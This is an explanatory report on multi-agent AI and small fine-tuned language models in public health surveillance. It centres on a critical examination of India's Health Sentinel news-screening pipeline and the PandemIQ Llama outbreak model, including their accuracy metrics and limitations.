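# Multi-agent AI and small purpose-built models in public health systems: trust, reliability and safety

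## What public health systems ask of AI agents and small models

Public health protects the health of whole populations, while clinical medicine treats individual patients. Government bodies do most of this work, including local and state health departments, national agencies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the World Health Organization (WHO). Much of their daily work is handling information. They count cases, look for signs of outbreaks, keep records of who has which disease, write reports on what is happening, and advise ministers, schools and hospitals on how to respond. In the last few years, some have begun to give parts of this work to language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict and generate language.

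### What an agency does with data

Public health agencies learn of outbreaks in two ways. In *indicator-based surveillance*, they routinely count the cases that clinics, hospitals and laboratories report. A doctor who diagnoses measles, for example, notifies the health department, which adds the case to its count and compares the total with the number expected for the season. These counts are based on diagnoses, but they arrive late. In the older way of tracking influenza, clinicians count their own patients with flu-like illness and report the totals. In *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases*, Yang, Shan and colleagues describe this method as subjective, often delayed and prone to undercounting. In *event-based surveillance*, agencies watch news, rumours and other informal sources for signs of an outbreak, using established services such as ProMED-mail and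 HealthMap. A newspaper can report that children are sick days before any laboratory has a result, but the report can be wrong.

Electronic case reporting speeds up official disease reporting, though someone still has to analyse the reports. Altarum's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Public Health Data Modernization* (2025), an explainer from a US nonprofit that helps agencies with their data systems, describes four steps: a patient is diagnosed with a reportable disease, the clinic enters the diagnosis in the patient's electronic record, the entry automatically triggers a case report that is validated and sent to the right agency, and the agency can act on it immediately.

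The other jobs are slower. A disease registry is a standing list of the people in an area with a given condition, such as cancer, and its staff spend much of their time turning doctors' free text into standard codes. A situation report is a short document that an agency issues at regular intervals during an outbreak, with the latest counts and what they mean. Advice on measures covers steps such as vaccination drives, school exclusions and the distribution of antiviral drugs. A model that does one of these jobs well may be no use for the others, because news screening needs speed and many languages, registry coding needs the same answer for the same wording every time, and advice needs judgement about drawbacks that appear in no dataset.

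### One measles story, three arrangements

In an invented example, a local newspaper that is not in English reports that eleven pupils at a primary school have a fever and a rash. One mother says a doctor told her it was measles.

In a *pipeline*, the story goes through a fixed sequence of models and rules, each working on the output of the one before. A translation model turns the text into English. A classifier, which is a model that sorts items into categories, labels it as health news. An extraction model pulls out the disease, the place, the date and the number of people ill. A rule then puts an alert in an epidemiologist's queue if a district that had no measles cases last month now has three or more. Because the order never changes, engineers can test each stage on its own. The pipeline is weakest where one stage passes its output to the next. If the translation model writes "rash"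 where the original had the local word for measles, the extraction model records eleven cases of rash, the rule produces no alert, and the epidemiologist never sees the story.

An *agent* is a language model that plans steps and uses tools, such as search or a database, to reach a goal. Given the same story and an instruction to find out whether there is an outbreak, an agent might search for other coverage, query the department's case database for that district, look up the school's vaccination rate and draft a note. It chooses these steps itself, so on another day it might skip the database and draft the note from the newspaper alone. This flexibility is valuable when a story is incomplete in a way nobody anticipated, but it makes testing harder because a tester has to judge the steps as well as the answer.

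A *multi-agent system* splits the job among several agents, which have separate roles and pass work or messages to one another. One handles news, one queries case records, one estimates the risk of spread and one writes. An *orchestrator*, which can be another agent or an ordinary program, assigns the tasks and combines the results. In this case, it would send the newspaper story to the news agent, get back "eleven suspected cases, one reported diagnosis", pass the district's name to the records agent, and call the writing agent only after receiving both results. If the records showed two laboratory samples still pending, the orchestrator could send the news agent back to look for illness at neighbouring schools.

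People in the field use these words more loosely. Altarum defines agents as "smart computer programs that can work on their own to complete tasks", which would include much ordinary software. Yang and colleagues require an agent to take in information from its surroundings, reason about it with a language model, and act through outside tools. Any count of "agentic" systems therefore depends on the definition used.

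### General models and small ones

The choice of arrangement is separate from the choice of model. A *general model* is a large language model built for many tasks and used through prompts (written instructions). A *small purpose-built model* serves one task or field and is small enough to run on an agency's own computers.

Developers usually make small models by training an existing model further. *Fine-tuning* is further training on labelled examples of one task, such as several thousand news stories that epidemiologists have marked as outbreak or not. Some developers first use *domain adaptation*, which is further training on a large body of text from one field, such as medical abstracts, so that the model learns the field's vocabulary. Tang, Wang and colleagues survey 192 papers in the preprint *Large Language Models at Population Scale*. They find that prompting is common in work on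 misinformation and public debate, and that fine-tuning is common where a task needs specialist labels or has to handle numbers, as influenza forecasting does.

For the measles story, an agency could write a prompt for a general model in an afternoon. A small model would need weeks of labelling first and could do only that task. But the small model runs inside the agency's own network, so patient records don't have to leave it, and it stays the same until somebody retrains it, whereas a vendor can change or withdraw a hosted model. An agency can also combine the two, by using a general model at one stage of a pipeline or by letting an agent call a small model as a tool.

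### Recall, precision and F1

Whichever model an agency picks, it needs to know how often the output is right. But accuracy is a poor guide when outbreaks are rare. Suppose 10,000 news stories arrive in a day and 50 of them concern real outbreaks. A system that flags nothing would classify 9,950 of them correctly, for an accuracy of 99.5%, but it would be useless because it would miss all 50 outbreak stories.

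Two other measures deal with this. *Recall* is the share of true cases or events that a system finds, and *precision* is the share of its alerts or labels that are right. Write TP for true positives (real outbreaks that the system flagged), FP for false positives (false alarms) and FN for false negatives (real outbreaks that it missed). Then:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

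*F1* is the harmonic mean of the other two, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low. Here are two invented screening systems working on the same 10,000 stories:

| | Stories flagged | Real outbreak stories found | Missed | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide screen | 100 | 45 | 5 | 90% | 45% | 0.60 |
| Narrow screen | 40 | 36 | 14 | 72% | 90% | 0.80 |

The narrow screen has a much higher F1, but an agency with enough staff to check a hundred stories a day should probably still use the wide one, because it misses five where the narrow one misses fourteen. F1 gives recall and precision equal weight, but missing an outbreak is worse than checking a false alarm.

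A further difficulty with recall is that measuring it requires knowing what the system missed. People have labelled every item in a fixed test dataset, but nobody reads the thousands of stories that a system in service rejects, so its recall stays unknown unless staff sample them. A good score on a dataset is therefore weaker evidence than a measured result from a working system, though much stronger than a proposal that no health agency has tried.

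### Reliability, safety and trust

*Reliability* is how often the output is right, which recall and precision measure. *Safety* concerns the harm a wrong output or action does. *Trust* concerns whether people rely on the system as much as it deserves. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

A model that gets one measles story in twenty wrong is equally reliable wherever it is used, but it is safer in some uses than in others. If its output goes into an analyst's reading list, a mistake wastes a few minutes of the analyst's time. If its output goes straight into letters telling parents to keep unvaccinated children at home, the same error rate keeps healthy children out of school and leaves others exposed. Tang and colleagues make a similar point about the whole field, noting that a clinical model's false statement may affect a single patient, while a false epidemic alert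 or a badly judged public message can affect a population.

People can trust a system too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should have questioned it. The opposite happens when analysts stop opening alerts after fifty false alarms, and even a system with 90% recall is then useless. Better reliability does not automatically fix either problem, and it may increase automation bias, since people have less reason to check a system that is seldom wrong.

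### How far use has gone

CDC counted 103 AI use cases as of December 31, 2025. Of these, 29 were not yet deployed, 31 were in pilot, 35 were deployed and 8 were retired, according to a breakdown from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, in Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is surging across HHS, jumping 148% at the FDA*. (The article prints these figures as percentages, but they add up to 103, so they are evidently counts.) CDC's total rose 87% in a year, though the think tank warned that some of the growth across the health department may come from new reporting rules.

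Almost 10% of CDC's AI use cases in 2025 were agentic, according to FedScoop's *CDC releases AI strategy, guidance with eye toward ‘agentic’ uses*. That is about ten tools, or roughly a third of the agentic tools in the US Department of Health and Human Services. CDC's first AI strategy encourages more of them, and staff already use one to search literature and policy documents. FedScoop defines an agentic tool as one that can carry out specific tasks autonomously, so the figure doesn't show how many of the ten involve several agents working together. If the ten were spread across the inventory's stages in the same proportions as the other tools, three or four would have been in regular use.

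Much of what CDC runs is older and simpler than this. Its National Syndromic Surveillance Program applies machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data without being programmed for each one, to patients' symptoms in emergency department records. CDC says the program has improved outbreak detection and sped up responses, but gives no figures to support this.

State agencies are further behind. *The State of AI in Public Health* (2026), from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), draws on a 2025 survey of state and territorial agencies. Only six respondents (14%) used AI for disease surveillance, anomaly detection or predictive modelling. The most common uses were office efficiency and writing content or reports, at 30% each, and about a third of agencies used no AI. Most had some AI policy, typically a statewide one. When asked about barriers, 64% named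 the lack of established guidance on AI in public health, 55% a lack of skills among staff, and 45% worries about the accuracy of AI-based data.

The best figures on AI use in local health departments come from a survey that the National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO) ran in January and February 2024. It invited a random sample of 1,200 departments, and 43% replied. NACCHO's *2024 Public Health Informatics Profile Highlights Need for Increased Investments* (2024) reported that only 5% were using AI, mostly to produce communication materials, and that 78% saw threats in it, above all unreliable output and risks to data security. The share using AI has very likely risen since, given how cheap and common chatbots have become, but the size of the increase is unknown. In July 2026, TechTarget's *CHAI launches AI adoption support for public health agencies* still relied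 on the NACCHO survey to show that local agencies lag. The article reported a programme of pilots from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry and academic collaborative. CHAI (2026) planned to start them that autumn in ten jurisdictions, with up to 2,000 staff licences.

WHO runs the system with the widest reach. WHO's *Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources* describes the platform of that name (EIOS), a long-standing collaboration with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that gathers public online sources in near real time so that analysts in governments and international bodies can detect and assess threats. EIOS dates from 2017, and version 2.0 added new AI functions in October 2025, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. On October 12, 2026, WHO announced a plan for every country to be able to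 detect new threats within 24 hours by 2030, as Down To Earth's *WHO pandemic hub aims to detect new outbreaks within 24 hours* (2026) reported. In the accompanying release, carried by allAfrica, WHO said that more than 125 member states and 30 organisations use EIOS, that its community has over 4,000 experts, and that the platform draws on thousands of sources a day.

These figures describe the reach of EIOS and don't measure what share of health events it detects. The closest WHO's page comes to reporting an effect is a testimonial from Paolo Tizzani of the World Organisation for Animal Health, who attributes roughly 10 to 15% of official reports of exceptional animal health events to information from EIOS. From WHO's description, EIOS appears to be software that collects and sorts information for human analysts rather than a team of agents.

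### What advocates promise

Altarum's explainer proposes multi-agent systems for five areas of public health, including emergency response, where agents would mirror the roles of a human incident command team. Altarum lists robustness as one benefit and says the "system continues functioning even if individual agents fail" because the others learn to compensate. It cites no test of this claim, and it offers services to agencies that take its advice.

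The claim holds when an agent crashes. In the measles example, the orchestrator can detect that the records agent's result is missing and call a substitute. But the news agent might instead return "eleven confirmed measles cases" when the newspaper reported eleven children with a rash. Because the agent returned a result, nothing prompts the orchestrator to replace it, and the risk estimate and the draft alert both start from a false case count. Dividing work among specialists can make this worse, since each may be the only agent that handled its piece of the evidence.

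In a 2026 medical journal article, Yang and colleagues propose using AI agents as "24/7 digital epidemiologists". They divide epidemic work into surveillance, risk evaluation, early warning and decision support, with agents at each stage. Their example is a hypothetical virus that jumps from animals to people. A surveillance agent finds a cluster of social media posts about severe coughs and dying poultry and matches it to an unidentified viral signal in local wastewater. A risk agent runs a simulation and calculates that each infected person could soon be infecting more than 2.5 others. A warning agent then drafts one alert for disease control officials and another for community health workers, and a person must verify both drafts.

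The paper gives a clear picture of what people hope for, but only that, because it is a viewpoint and its outbreak is hypothetical. It cites studies as evidence of the practical superiority of such orchestrated systems. By its own summary, though, one of these is a theoretical framework, and others test single components, such as a model that detected COVID-19 signals on Twitter about a week before official data, or anomaly detection that beat fixed thresholds. Those results are useful, but they leave open whether agents that hand work to one another would do better than the same components in a plain pipeline.

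The paper lists circular reporting as an unsolved problem: several sources repeat one original and look like independent confirmation. This matters because the paper's design alerts human experts only when several indicators agree, and a single alarming news story could increase both social media posts and web searches for "fever". The paper also acknowledges that authorities often fail to act in time because of bureaucracy and a lack of political will, which faster detection does not fix.

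Research can't yet settle much of this. Tang and colleagues observe that the evidence on language models in health comes mainly from clinical medicine, in tasks such as diagnosis and medical documentation. Good performance at summarising a patient's notes doesn't establish that a model can pick one outbreak out of ten thousand news stories, or handle case counts that arrive late and incomplete. Of the public health papers they found, more than half concern surveillance or health communication, and only 18 deal with forecasting. Most depend on proprietary models, so there is less evidence on the small models that an agency could run itself. The data are only in English in 80.7% of the papers, and an agency that screens news in Hausa or Khmer has little reason to trust an English score until somebody repeats the test in those languages.

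## Screening news for outbreaks: what gets through and what is lost

India's National Centre for Disease Control (NCDC) has screened news since April 2022 with Health Sentinel, a system built by Wadhwani AI, a developer in New Delhi. Its developers have published how each stage works, so readers can trace where a story might drop out. NCDC's Media Scanning and Verification Cell has looked for outbreaks in the press since 2008, according to NCDC's *IDSP Key Activities & Achievements*. Before the software arrived, according to Wadhwani AI, the cell's staff read about 20 newspapers a day, half in English and half in Hindi, along with links from Google Alerts, and sent warnings to state officials by email or text message.

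Pant, Grandhe and colleagues (2025) describe the current design in *Health Sentinel*. Most of them worked at Wadhwani AI and two at NCDC, so the people who built and use the system also tested it. The system is a pipeline with no agents. It turns news articles into *events*, which are short records with five fields: the disease, the place, whether the article reports cases or deaths, the number, and whether that number is new or cumulative. It covers 122 human and animal diseases.

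### Collection and the first filters

Articles come from three sources. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies large parts of the web, supplies new articles every few hours. Google Alerts returns pages that match the developers' list of about 7,000 disease keywords. The developers wrote their own crawlers for local news sites that neither service covers.

The system keeps only each page's title and description, a short summary that the publisher puts in the page's code. The full text is hard to extract reliably because every site mixes articles with advertisements differently. Wadhwani AI argues that the title and description hold most of the relevant information anyway. That is true of a story headed "32 new cases of coronavirus were detected in Delhi", but an outbreak in its first days may appear only as a detail in a story about something else. If a newspaper runs "Parents protest over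 dirty water at school" and mentions eleven sick children in the fifth paragraph, the system misses those cases. Pant and colleagues acknowledge the problem and are writing software to read the full text on selected sites.

Simple rules then remove old articles, articles in languages other than the 13 the system supports, and articles from blocked websites. The blocklist includes non-Indian news sites, which removes more than 90% of the articles about events elsewhere. An earlier version accepted only sites already known to write about outbreaks in India. The blocklist is safer because it lets in new local news sites by default. But the system still misses Indian outbreaks reported only by foreign outlets, and anything published in unsupported languages such as Maithili or Santali. The developers also block sources they have found unreliable, so the system would miss an accurate cholera report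 from a site blocked for exaggerating in the past.

### A relevance classifier for each language

About 87% of the articles that pass these rules contain nothing about a health event. Keyword matching can't remove them all, because an article such as "What is Dengue? 10 ways to stay safe this monsoon" contains a relevant keyword but reports no outbreak. The developers therefore fine-tuned a separate classifier for each of the 13 languages. All the classifiers are BERT-family models, which are fairly small language models that analyse a passage as a whole and are better suited to sorting text than writing it.

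The team labelled 34,527 English articles by hand for training, 7,374 as relevant and 27,153 as irrelevant, and deliberately included health advice among the irrelevant articles. They tried several models for each language and kept the one with the best recall, because later stages can remove irrelevant articles but can't recover relevant ones that were missed. On the test articles, recall was 96% for English and between 94% (Oriya) and 97% (Hindi) for the other languages. Precision was between 95% and 99%.

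The classifier scores almost equally well in Assamese and English because the team had no labelled articles in the other 12 languages and used machine translations of the English ones. The test articles for those languages evidently came from the same translated set, so the 96% recall for Tamil is recall on English journalism machine-translated into Tamil. The classifier is unlikely to perform so evenly on articles originally written in each language. A Tamil reporter, for example, might use a local name for a fever that no translation from English would produce, and Pant and colleagues don't report how often the classifier misses such stories.

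### Translation and the place filter

IndicTrans2, an open translation model, translates the accepted articles into English because the models used in later steps work better in English. Pant and colleagues found that it sometimes mistranslates the names of diseases and places. When they fine-tuned it to handle names correctly, it translated names better but its overall performance got worse.

One of the paper's sample articles says that hospitals in Coimbatore vaccinated 3,353 people against rabies, and that there were 2,539 "rabies cases" and 814 dog bites. Rabies is almost always fatal, so 2,539 cases in one city would be a catastrophe. But the two smaller numbers add up to 3,353, so the "cases" are probably people who came in for a vaccine. Whether the reporter or the translation model made the mistake, a later stage receives only the garbled version.

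The next filter keeps only articles that mention both a disease and a place in India. It finds diseases with a keyword list and a model that recognises disease names, and it finds places with a list of the names of India's states, districts and sub-districts, including common variants. It can discard relevant reports from local newspapers, which may omit the district because their readers already know it, as in the headline "Fever kills three in weavers' colony". It can also discard an article if the place name is mistranslated.

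Screening can also let the wrong articles through. *What's unusual in online disease outbreak news?* (2011), a study of automatic health alerts, pointed out that one report may name the country of the outbreak, the news organisation's country, the country sending help and countries with past outbreaks. An article about Indian doctors flying to a cholera outbreak abroad names a disease and a place in India, so it gets through.

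### Extracting the event

The developers have built two versions of this stage. The older version put the disease and place that the filter had found into set questions, such as "How many new cases of [Disease] are there in [Location]?", and recorded a question-answering model's answers. If an article had no numbers, a second model judged whether the text implied a statement such as "Cases of [Disease] have risen in [Location]". The newer version gives a large language model the article, a written definition of a health event and a few worked examples, and instructs it to list every event in a fixed format. If the model returns nothing, the system prompts it again to look for events without numbers.

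The difference is clearest in a headline reporting one death and "347 Falls Ill" from a mystery illness in the city of Eluru. The older version recorded 347 deaths from a disease called "Falls". GPT-4o-mini, a general model from OpenAI, correctly recorded 347 cases and one death from a "Mysterious Disease". The older version takes its disease names from the filter, so the filter must have accepted "Falls" as a disease. The actual illness had no name, so the article may have passed the filter only because the headline mistakenly used "Falls" instead of "Fall".

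Pant and colleagues tested the whole pipeline on 1,005 articles from before the system went into service. Of these, 610 reported events and 395 did not, and they covered 71 diseases and more than 250 places. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, which appear in the results below, are open models that an agency can run on its own computers.

| Extraction model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Relevant articles with at least one event extracted |
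|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (older version) | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 92% |

Precision, recall and F1 here refer to individual events. When an article contained several events, the models often missed some, and they mistook new cases for running totals. Even GPT-4o-mini exactly matched the correct answer only 61% of the time.

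Pant and colleagues rate GPT-4o-mini best overall, and it has the highest F1. For outbreak screening, though, the last column probably matters more. An analyst can open an article and correct a wrong number in a minute, but will never see an article with no extracted event. GPT-4o-mini extracted no event from about 49 of the 610 relevant articles, and Gemma from about 24. These counts leave out some errors, since the measure apparently counts an article as detected even when the extracted event is wrong.

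A bigger problem with the test is that human scanners had already caught the articles used in it. It therefore can't measure how well the software finds the small regional stories that people missed, which were the main reason to build it. Pant and colleagues also don't break the results down by original language, so we don't know how much translation reduces the software's performance.

Wadhwani AI had earlier reported much higher F1 scores for a question-answering version (0.85 in English, 0.82 in Hindi and 0.81 in Telugu), counting an event as correct only if every field matched. The same general method scored 0.40 on the 1,005 articles. The two tests used different articles and somewhat different models, and the system had expanded from about 40 diseases to 122, so the lower score doesn't prove that the software got worse. But a health department that saw only the earlier scores would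 have expected far too much of the system.

### Standard names

Newspapers write "lung fever" where health officials write "pneumonia". An expert-checked dictionary converts such terms, and a language model tries to match the rest to one of the 122 standard diseases. If nothing fits, the event goes under "Others". A new disease would also end up there, among irrelevant items such as "cricket fever".

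A dictionary similarly assigns each place to a state, district and sub-district, and a language model handles the names that the dictionary can't match. Pant and colleagues found that the model is often right about the state but tends to invent districts. They therefore run the prompt several times and leave the field blank unless every answer is the same.

This is a sensible precaution, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The published prompt may make such errors more likely, because one of its four worked examples contains a mistake. The example is a story about malaria in Gaya, in the state of Bihar, and its sample answer lists the districts as "Gaya, Darbhanga", although Darbhanga does not appear in the story.

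### Removing duplicates

Twenty outlets may report the same outbreak, but reviewers need to see it only once. The system turns each article into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar meanings close together, and scores the similarity of each pair of articles from the same day. Rules based on the extracted diseases and places set the score two events need to match. Events linked by a chain of matches go into the same cluster.

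The chains can join events that have little in common. In an example from the paper, two events have a similarity of only 0.23 but end up in the same cluster because a third event matches them at 0.75 and 0.89. The connecting event usually has a blank or vague field. For instance, an event with no district can join one in Malappuram to one in Kozhikode, two districts in Kerala. A final check solves this case by splitting any cluster whose events contradict each other. But two diarrhoea outbreaks in the same state, both with a blank district, don't contradict each other, and a reviewer may see them as one. Leaving districts blank at the previous stage protects against invented ones but makes this more likely.

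Health experts grouped 869 events from seven days in 2024 by hand, which gave 503 clusters, and Pant and colleagues compared the system's clusters with theirs. Their main measure was the adjusted Rand index (ARI). The Rand index (RI) is the share of all pairs of events that the system treated as the experts did, either together or apart, and the adjustment removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

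ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (maximum RI − expected RI)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The system averaged 0.89 and ranged from 0.79 to 0.99. That is good, but the score doesn't distinguish between listing one outbreak twice, which wastes a minute of a reviewer's time, and merging two outbreaks, which can drop one of them from the list.

The system groups each day's events separately, so a story that runs from Monday to Friday can count as five events. The total number of "unique" events is therefore much larger than the number of outbreaks.

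### What reaches the experts

By the time of the 2025 paper, Health Sentinel had processed over 300 million articles and extracted over 95,000 events. NCDC's experts had shortlisted over 3,500 of these events, about 3.7%, as potential outbreaks. On a typical day the system reduces 375,000 articles to about 150 events, which a small team can read. The experts check these events against information from the ground before anyone sends an alert to state or district officials, but they can judge only the events the system passes to them.

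The 3.7% is not the system's precision. Pant and colleagues give three reasons why experts pass over an event: it is a duplicate that the system failed to merge, it is a common outbreak in its usual season, or the disease is always present in that area. Only the first is an error by the software. On a stricter standard the share is much lower. Wadhwani AI's *Early Warning for Outbreaks*, a page with data to January 2026, counts 437 confirmed outbreaks from over 110,000 events, or about 0.4%. (The same page also gives 182,521 events and 1,106 potential outbreaks, without explaining the difference.)

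### Why rare events swamp a good classifier

Low percentages like these are normal for any system that searches for something rare. To see why, take an invented classifier with a recall of 90% and a *specificity* of 95%, which means that it correctly rejects 95% of the irrelevant articles. If p is the share of incoming articles that are relevant, then:

precision = (recall × p) / (recall × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

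Here is the same classifier working on 100,000 articles from two different streams:

| | 13% relevant | 1 in 1,000 relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant articles | 13,000 | 100 |
| Relevant articles found | 11,700 | 90 |
| Relevant articles missed | 1,300 | 10 |
| Irrelevant articles flagged | 4,350 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 73% | 1.8% |

In the second column, the classifier still finds 90% of the relevant articles and wrongly flags 5% of the irrelevant ones. But irrelevant articles are so much more common in that stream that the false flags far outnumber the correct ones. For even half of its flags there to be correct, the classifier would need a specificity of about 99.9%.

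The first column uses Health Sentinel's own share of relevant articles, 13%. The share was 21% in the labelled articles, so the test scores slightly overstate precision in the live stream. If precision and recall were both 96% on the labelled articles, precision in the live stream would be about 93%. The drop is small because the classifiers wrongly accept few irrelevant articles.

But "relevant" at that stage includes every routine report of seasonal dengue. The experts shortlisted one event for roughly every 86,000 articles the system processed, and no single classifier could pick out those events with tolerable precision. Several filters in a row can, because each passes on a higher proportion of true reports than it received, although each also loses some.

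### The claims of 5,000 alerts, 98% and 150%

In November 2025 the news agency PTI reported striking results for Health Sentinel. Daily Excelsior carried the report in full as *AI tool in national disease surveillance helped issue over 5,000 alerts*. PTI attributed most of the results to a preprint that it said had not yet been peer reviewed. That preprint is the paper by Pant and colleagues, which had already appeared in July in the proceedings of a research workshop. Not all of the figures PTI reported are in the paper.

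Wadhwani AI's researchers gave PTI a figure of 5,000 alerts for April 2022 to April 2025, with no comparison. NDTV's *AI In Healthcare* reports that the Indian government put the total at over 4,500 in February 2026, which is lower than the earlier figure. The two figures may count different things, but neither statement defines an alert.

PTI also reported that the tool could have cut manual work by 98%. The paper contains no such figure, and PTI gave no baseline for it. Wadhwani AI does report that 98% of the central unit's media alerts in 2023 came from the tool, and somebody may have confused the two figures. Twelve days later IANS's *India to leverage AI, real-time data analytics to boost disease surveillance* repeated the workload claim, again without a method. Measuring the change in workload would require comparing the hours that staff spent on each alert before and after the tool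 was introduced. The number of articles that the software filters out doesn't show how much work it saved, because the staff never read 375,000 articles a day.

Pant and colleagues found that the number of events the cell published rose by 150% compared with earlier years, when only people scanned the news. IANS reported this as a 150% increase in "detection capacity", which is a bigger claim. More publications could mean better detection, but the news and the diseases also changed over those years. According to NCDC, the outbreaks reported by the states, a separate channel, rose from 728 in 2021 to 3,020 in 2024. News screening is unlikely to explain most of that fourfold increase, so some of the 150% rise in published events might have happened without the software.

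In 2024, Health Sentinel extracted 96% of the events that the cell published, and manual scanning found the other 4%. This shows that staff depend on the tool and that it misses some events. The 96% is not a measure of recall, because it leaves out events that neither the tool nor the staff found. It will also rise as staff do less scanning of their own, even if the software doesn't improve.

### Counting the outbreaks that nobody saw

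Reviewers can count the false alerts they reject, but to count misses, NCDC would have to sample the articles the system discards. Sampling works well when relevant articles are common. In the stream above where 13% of articles are relevant, 1,000 discarded articles would contain about 15 relevant ones. In the stream where 1 article in 1,000 is relevant, staff would have to read about 9,500 discarded articles to find one miss.

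If thirty outlets cover a cholera outbreak in a big city, the system can miss most of the articles and still raise the alert. But an outbreak in a remote village may get only one article, in a regional language, with a headline that leaves out the district. Nearly every weakness in the pipeline affects that article, so missed outbreaks are probably most common in the places where official reporting is also weakest.

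To count missed outbreaks, NCDC needs a record that doesn't depend on the news, and it already has one. States must report to it every week, even if they have no outbreaks, and in 2025 they reported 2,285 outbreaks. Staff could set aside those reported because of a media alert and look for the rest in Health Sentinel's events from the preceding weeks. They could then search the press by hand for each outbreak that was absent. If a newspaper had covered it, the pipeline lost it, and the stored articles would show at which stage. If no newspaper had, no news screen could have found it. The states' record is also incomplete, since about a fifth of reporting units sent in no data in 2025, but its gaps have different causes from Health Sentinel's.

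Hospital records offer a smaller and cleaner test. *Piloting an event-based surveillance model in private hospitals for early detection*, by Vaman, Solomon and colleagues, describes a trial in Kerala. According to Daily Excelsior, the researchers used an algorithm to look for clusters of patients with fever at six private hospitals in Kasaragod district between May and December 2023. It found 88 clusters, and the researchers verified ten as events, nine of them outbreaks, including dengue and COVID-19. Health Sentinel was in service throughout those months, so NCDC could check how many of the nine it had flagged, and when. Nine outbreaks are too few to estimate recall precisely, but they would be a start. Hindustan Times' *ICMR launches infectious disease surveillance network for early outbreak warnings* (2026) reports that the Indian Council of Medical Research launched such a network in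 November 2026, which may produce a much larger record. The network is meant to use health data in real time or near real time, and it covers pathogens from common microbes to rare and high-risk ones.

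## Are small purpose-built models as accurate as general ones?

Health Sentinel uses small classifiers to judge relevance and, in its newer version, a general model to extract events. An agency that wants to copy this split needs to know how the two kinds of model compare in accuracy at each stage. For sorting text into fixed categories, most studies find that a small model trained on labelled examples does at least as well as a general model given only a prompt. Small models have done badly at summaries and open-ended advice. However, most of these studies used general models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

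### Three ways to fit a model to a task

PandemIQ Llama is a useful case because its developers tried prompting, fine-tuning and domain adaptation on nearly the same model. A team at Boston University built it for outbreak work from Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An outbreak-reporting platform called BEACON uses it. In *PandemIQ Llama*, Yang, Talaei and colleagues tested it on a public dataset of 1,508 outbreak reports with 30 questions each, such as which disease caused the outbreak, where it was and how many people fell ill. Seven questions need a free-text answer, and 23 offer fixed options such as "Yes", "No" and "Cannot Infer".

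| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| Prompted with the dataset's own questions | 47.71% |
| Prompted with tailored questions | 59.79% |
| Fine-tuned | 77.38% |
| Domain-adapted, then fine-tuned (PandemIQ Llama) | 86.07% |

*Prompting* changes only the model's input. The tailored prompts added epidemiological background and guidance on how to reason about each type of question, which raised the score by 12 points without any training.

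*Fine-tuning* changes the model itself. Each training example is a report, a question and the right answer, and the training adjusts the parameters so that the right answer becomes more probable. Changing all 8 billion parameters is expensive, so the team used a common shortcut called LoRA:

W′ = W + 2BA

Here W is one of the model's large grids of parameters, which fine-tuning leaves unchanged, and B and A are two narrow grids whose values are learned during fine-tuning. Their width is called the rank. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. B and A together hold 0.4% as many at rank 8 and 12.5% as many at rank 256. A higher rank lets fine-tuning change the model more.

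In *domain adaptation*, the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the field's texts, as it did in its original training, without using questions and answers. PandemIQ's corpus has about 5.7 billion tokens from 508,924 documents on 16 pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Fourteen infectious disease experts guided the choice of sources. About 93% of the tokens come from PubMed Central, an archive of research papers, and 1.4% come from WHO. None of the seven sources is a news outlet, so the model learned far more about scientific writing than about local news writing. The training took 1,920 GPU-hours, or two days on 40 high-end chips.

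The last step in the table compares two models with different starting points. PandemIQ started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, while the model that the team only fine-tuned started from the "Instruct" version, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. Some of the 8.69-point difference could come from that.

The difference also depends on how heavily the team fine-tuned the models. PandemIQ scored 17.32 points higher than the unadapted model at rank 8, but only 8.69 points higher at rank 256, the highest rank they tried. Between ranks 128 and 256, PandemIQ gained 0.4 points while the unadapted model gained 3.4, so heavier fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap further. Domain adaptation therefore probably matters most to an agency that has the resources only for light fine-tuning.

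### The comparison with GPT-4o

GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024, answered 79.21% of the questions correctly with tailored prompts, about 7 points below PandemIQ. With the dataset's own questions as prompts, it answered only 64.61% correctly. Tailoring the prompts therefore raised its score by 14.6 points, about twice the gap between the two models. A health department that compared PandemIQ with GPT-4o without tailoring GPT-4o's prompts would have seen PandemIQ lead by 21 points, mostly because of the prompts.

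The comparison also favours PandemIQ because the team fine-tuned it on answered reports from the same dataset but gave GPT-4o no worked examples. If a report describes an outbreak on a poultry farm and doesn't mention the workers, the right answer to "Were animal workers infected?" could be "No" or "Cannot Infer", depending on the convention used by the people who labelled the data. A fine-tuned model can learn that convention from hundreds of examples, but a model prompted without examples isn't shown it. Putting a few answered reports in GPT-4o's prompt would have made the test fairer.

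PandemIQ's corpus runs to April 2024, so it may cover some of the same outbreaks as the test reports. Yang, Talaei and colleagues don't mention checking for this overlap.

PandemIQ did worst on the three questions in each report that ask for the standard codes of the country, state and city:

| Model | Location codes correct | Other answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| PandemIQ Llama | 56.08% | 89.40% |
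| GPT-4o, tailored prompts | 54.94% | 81.91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned only | 49.71% | 80.46% |

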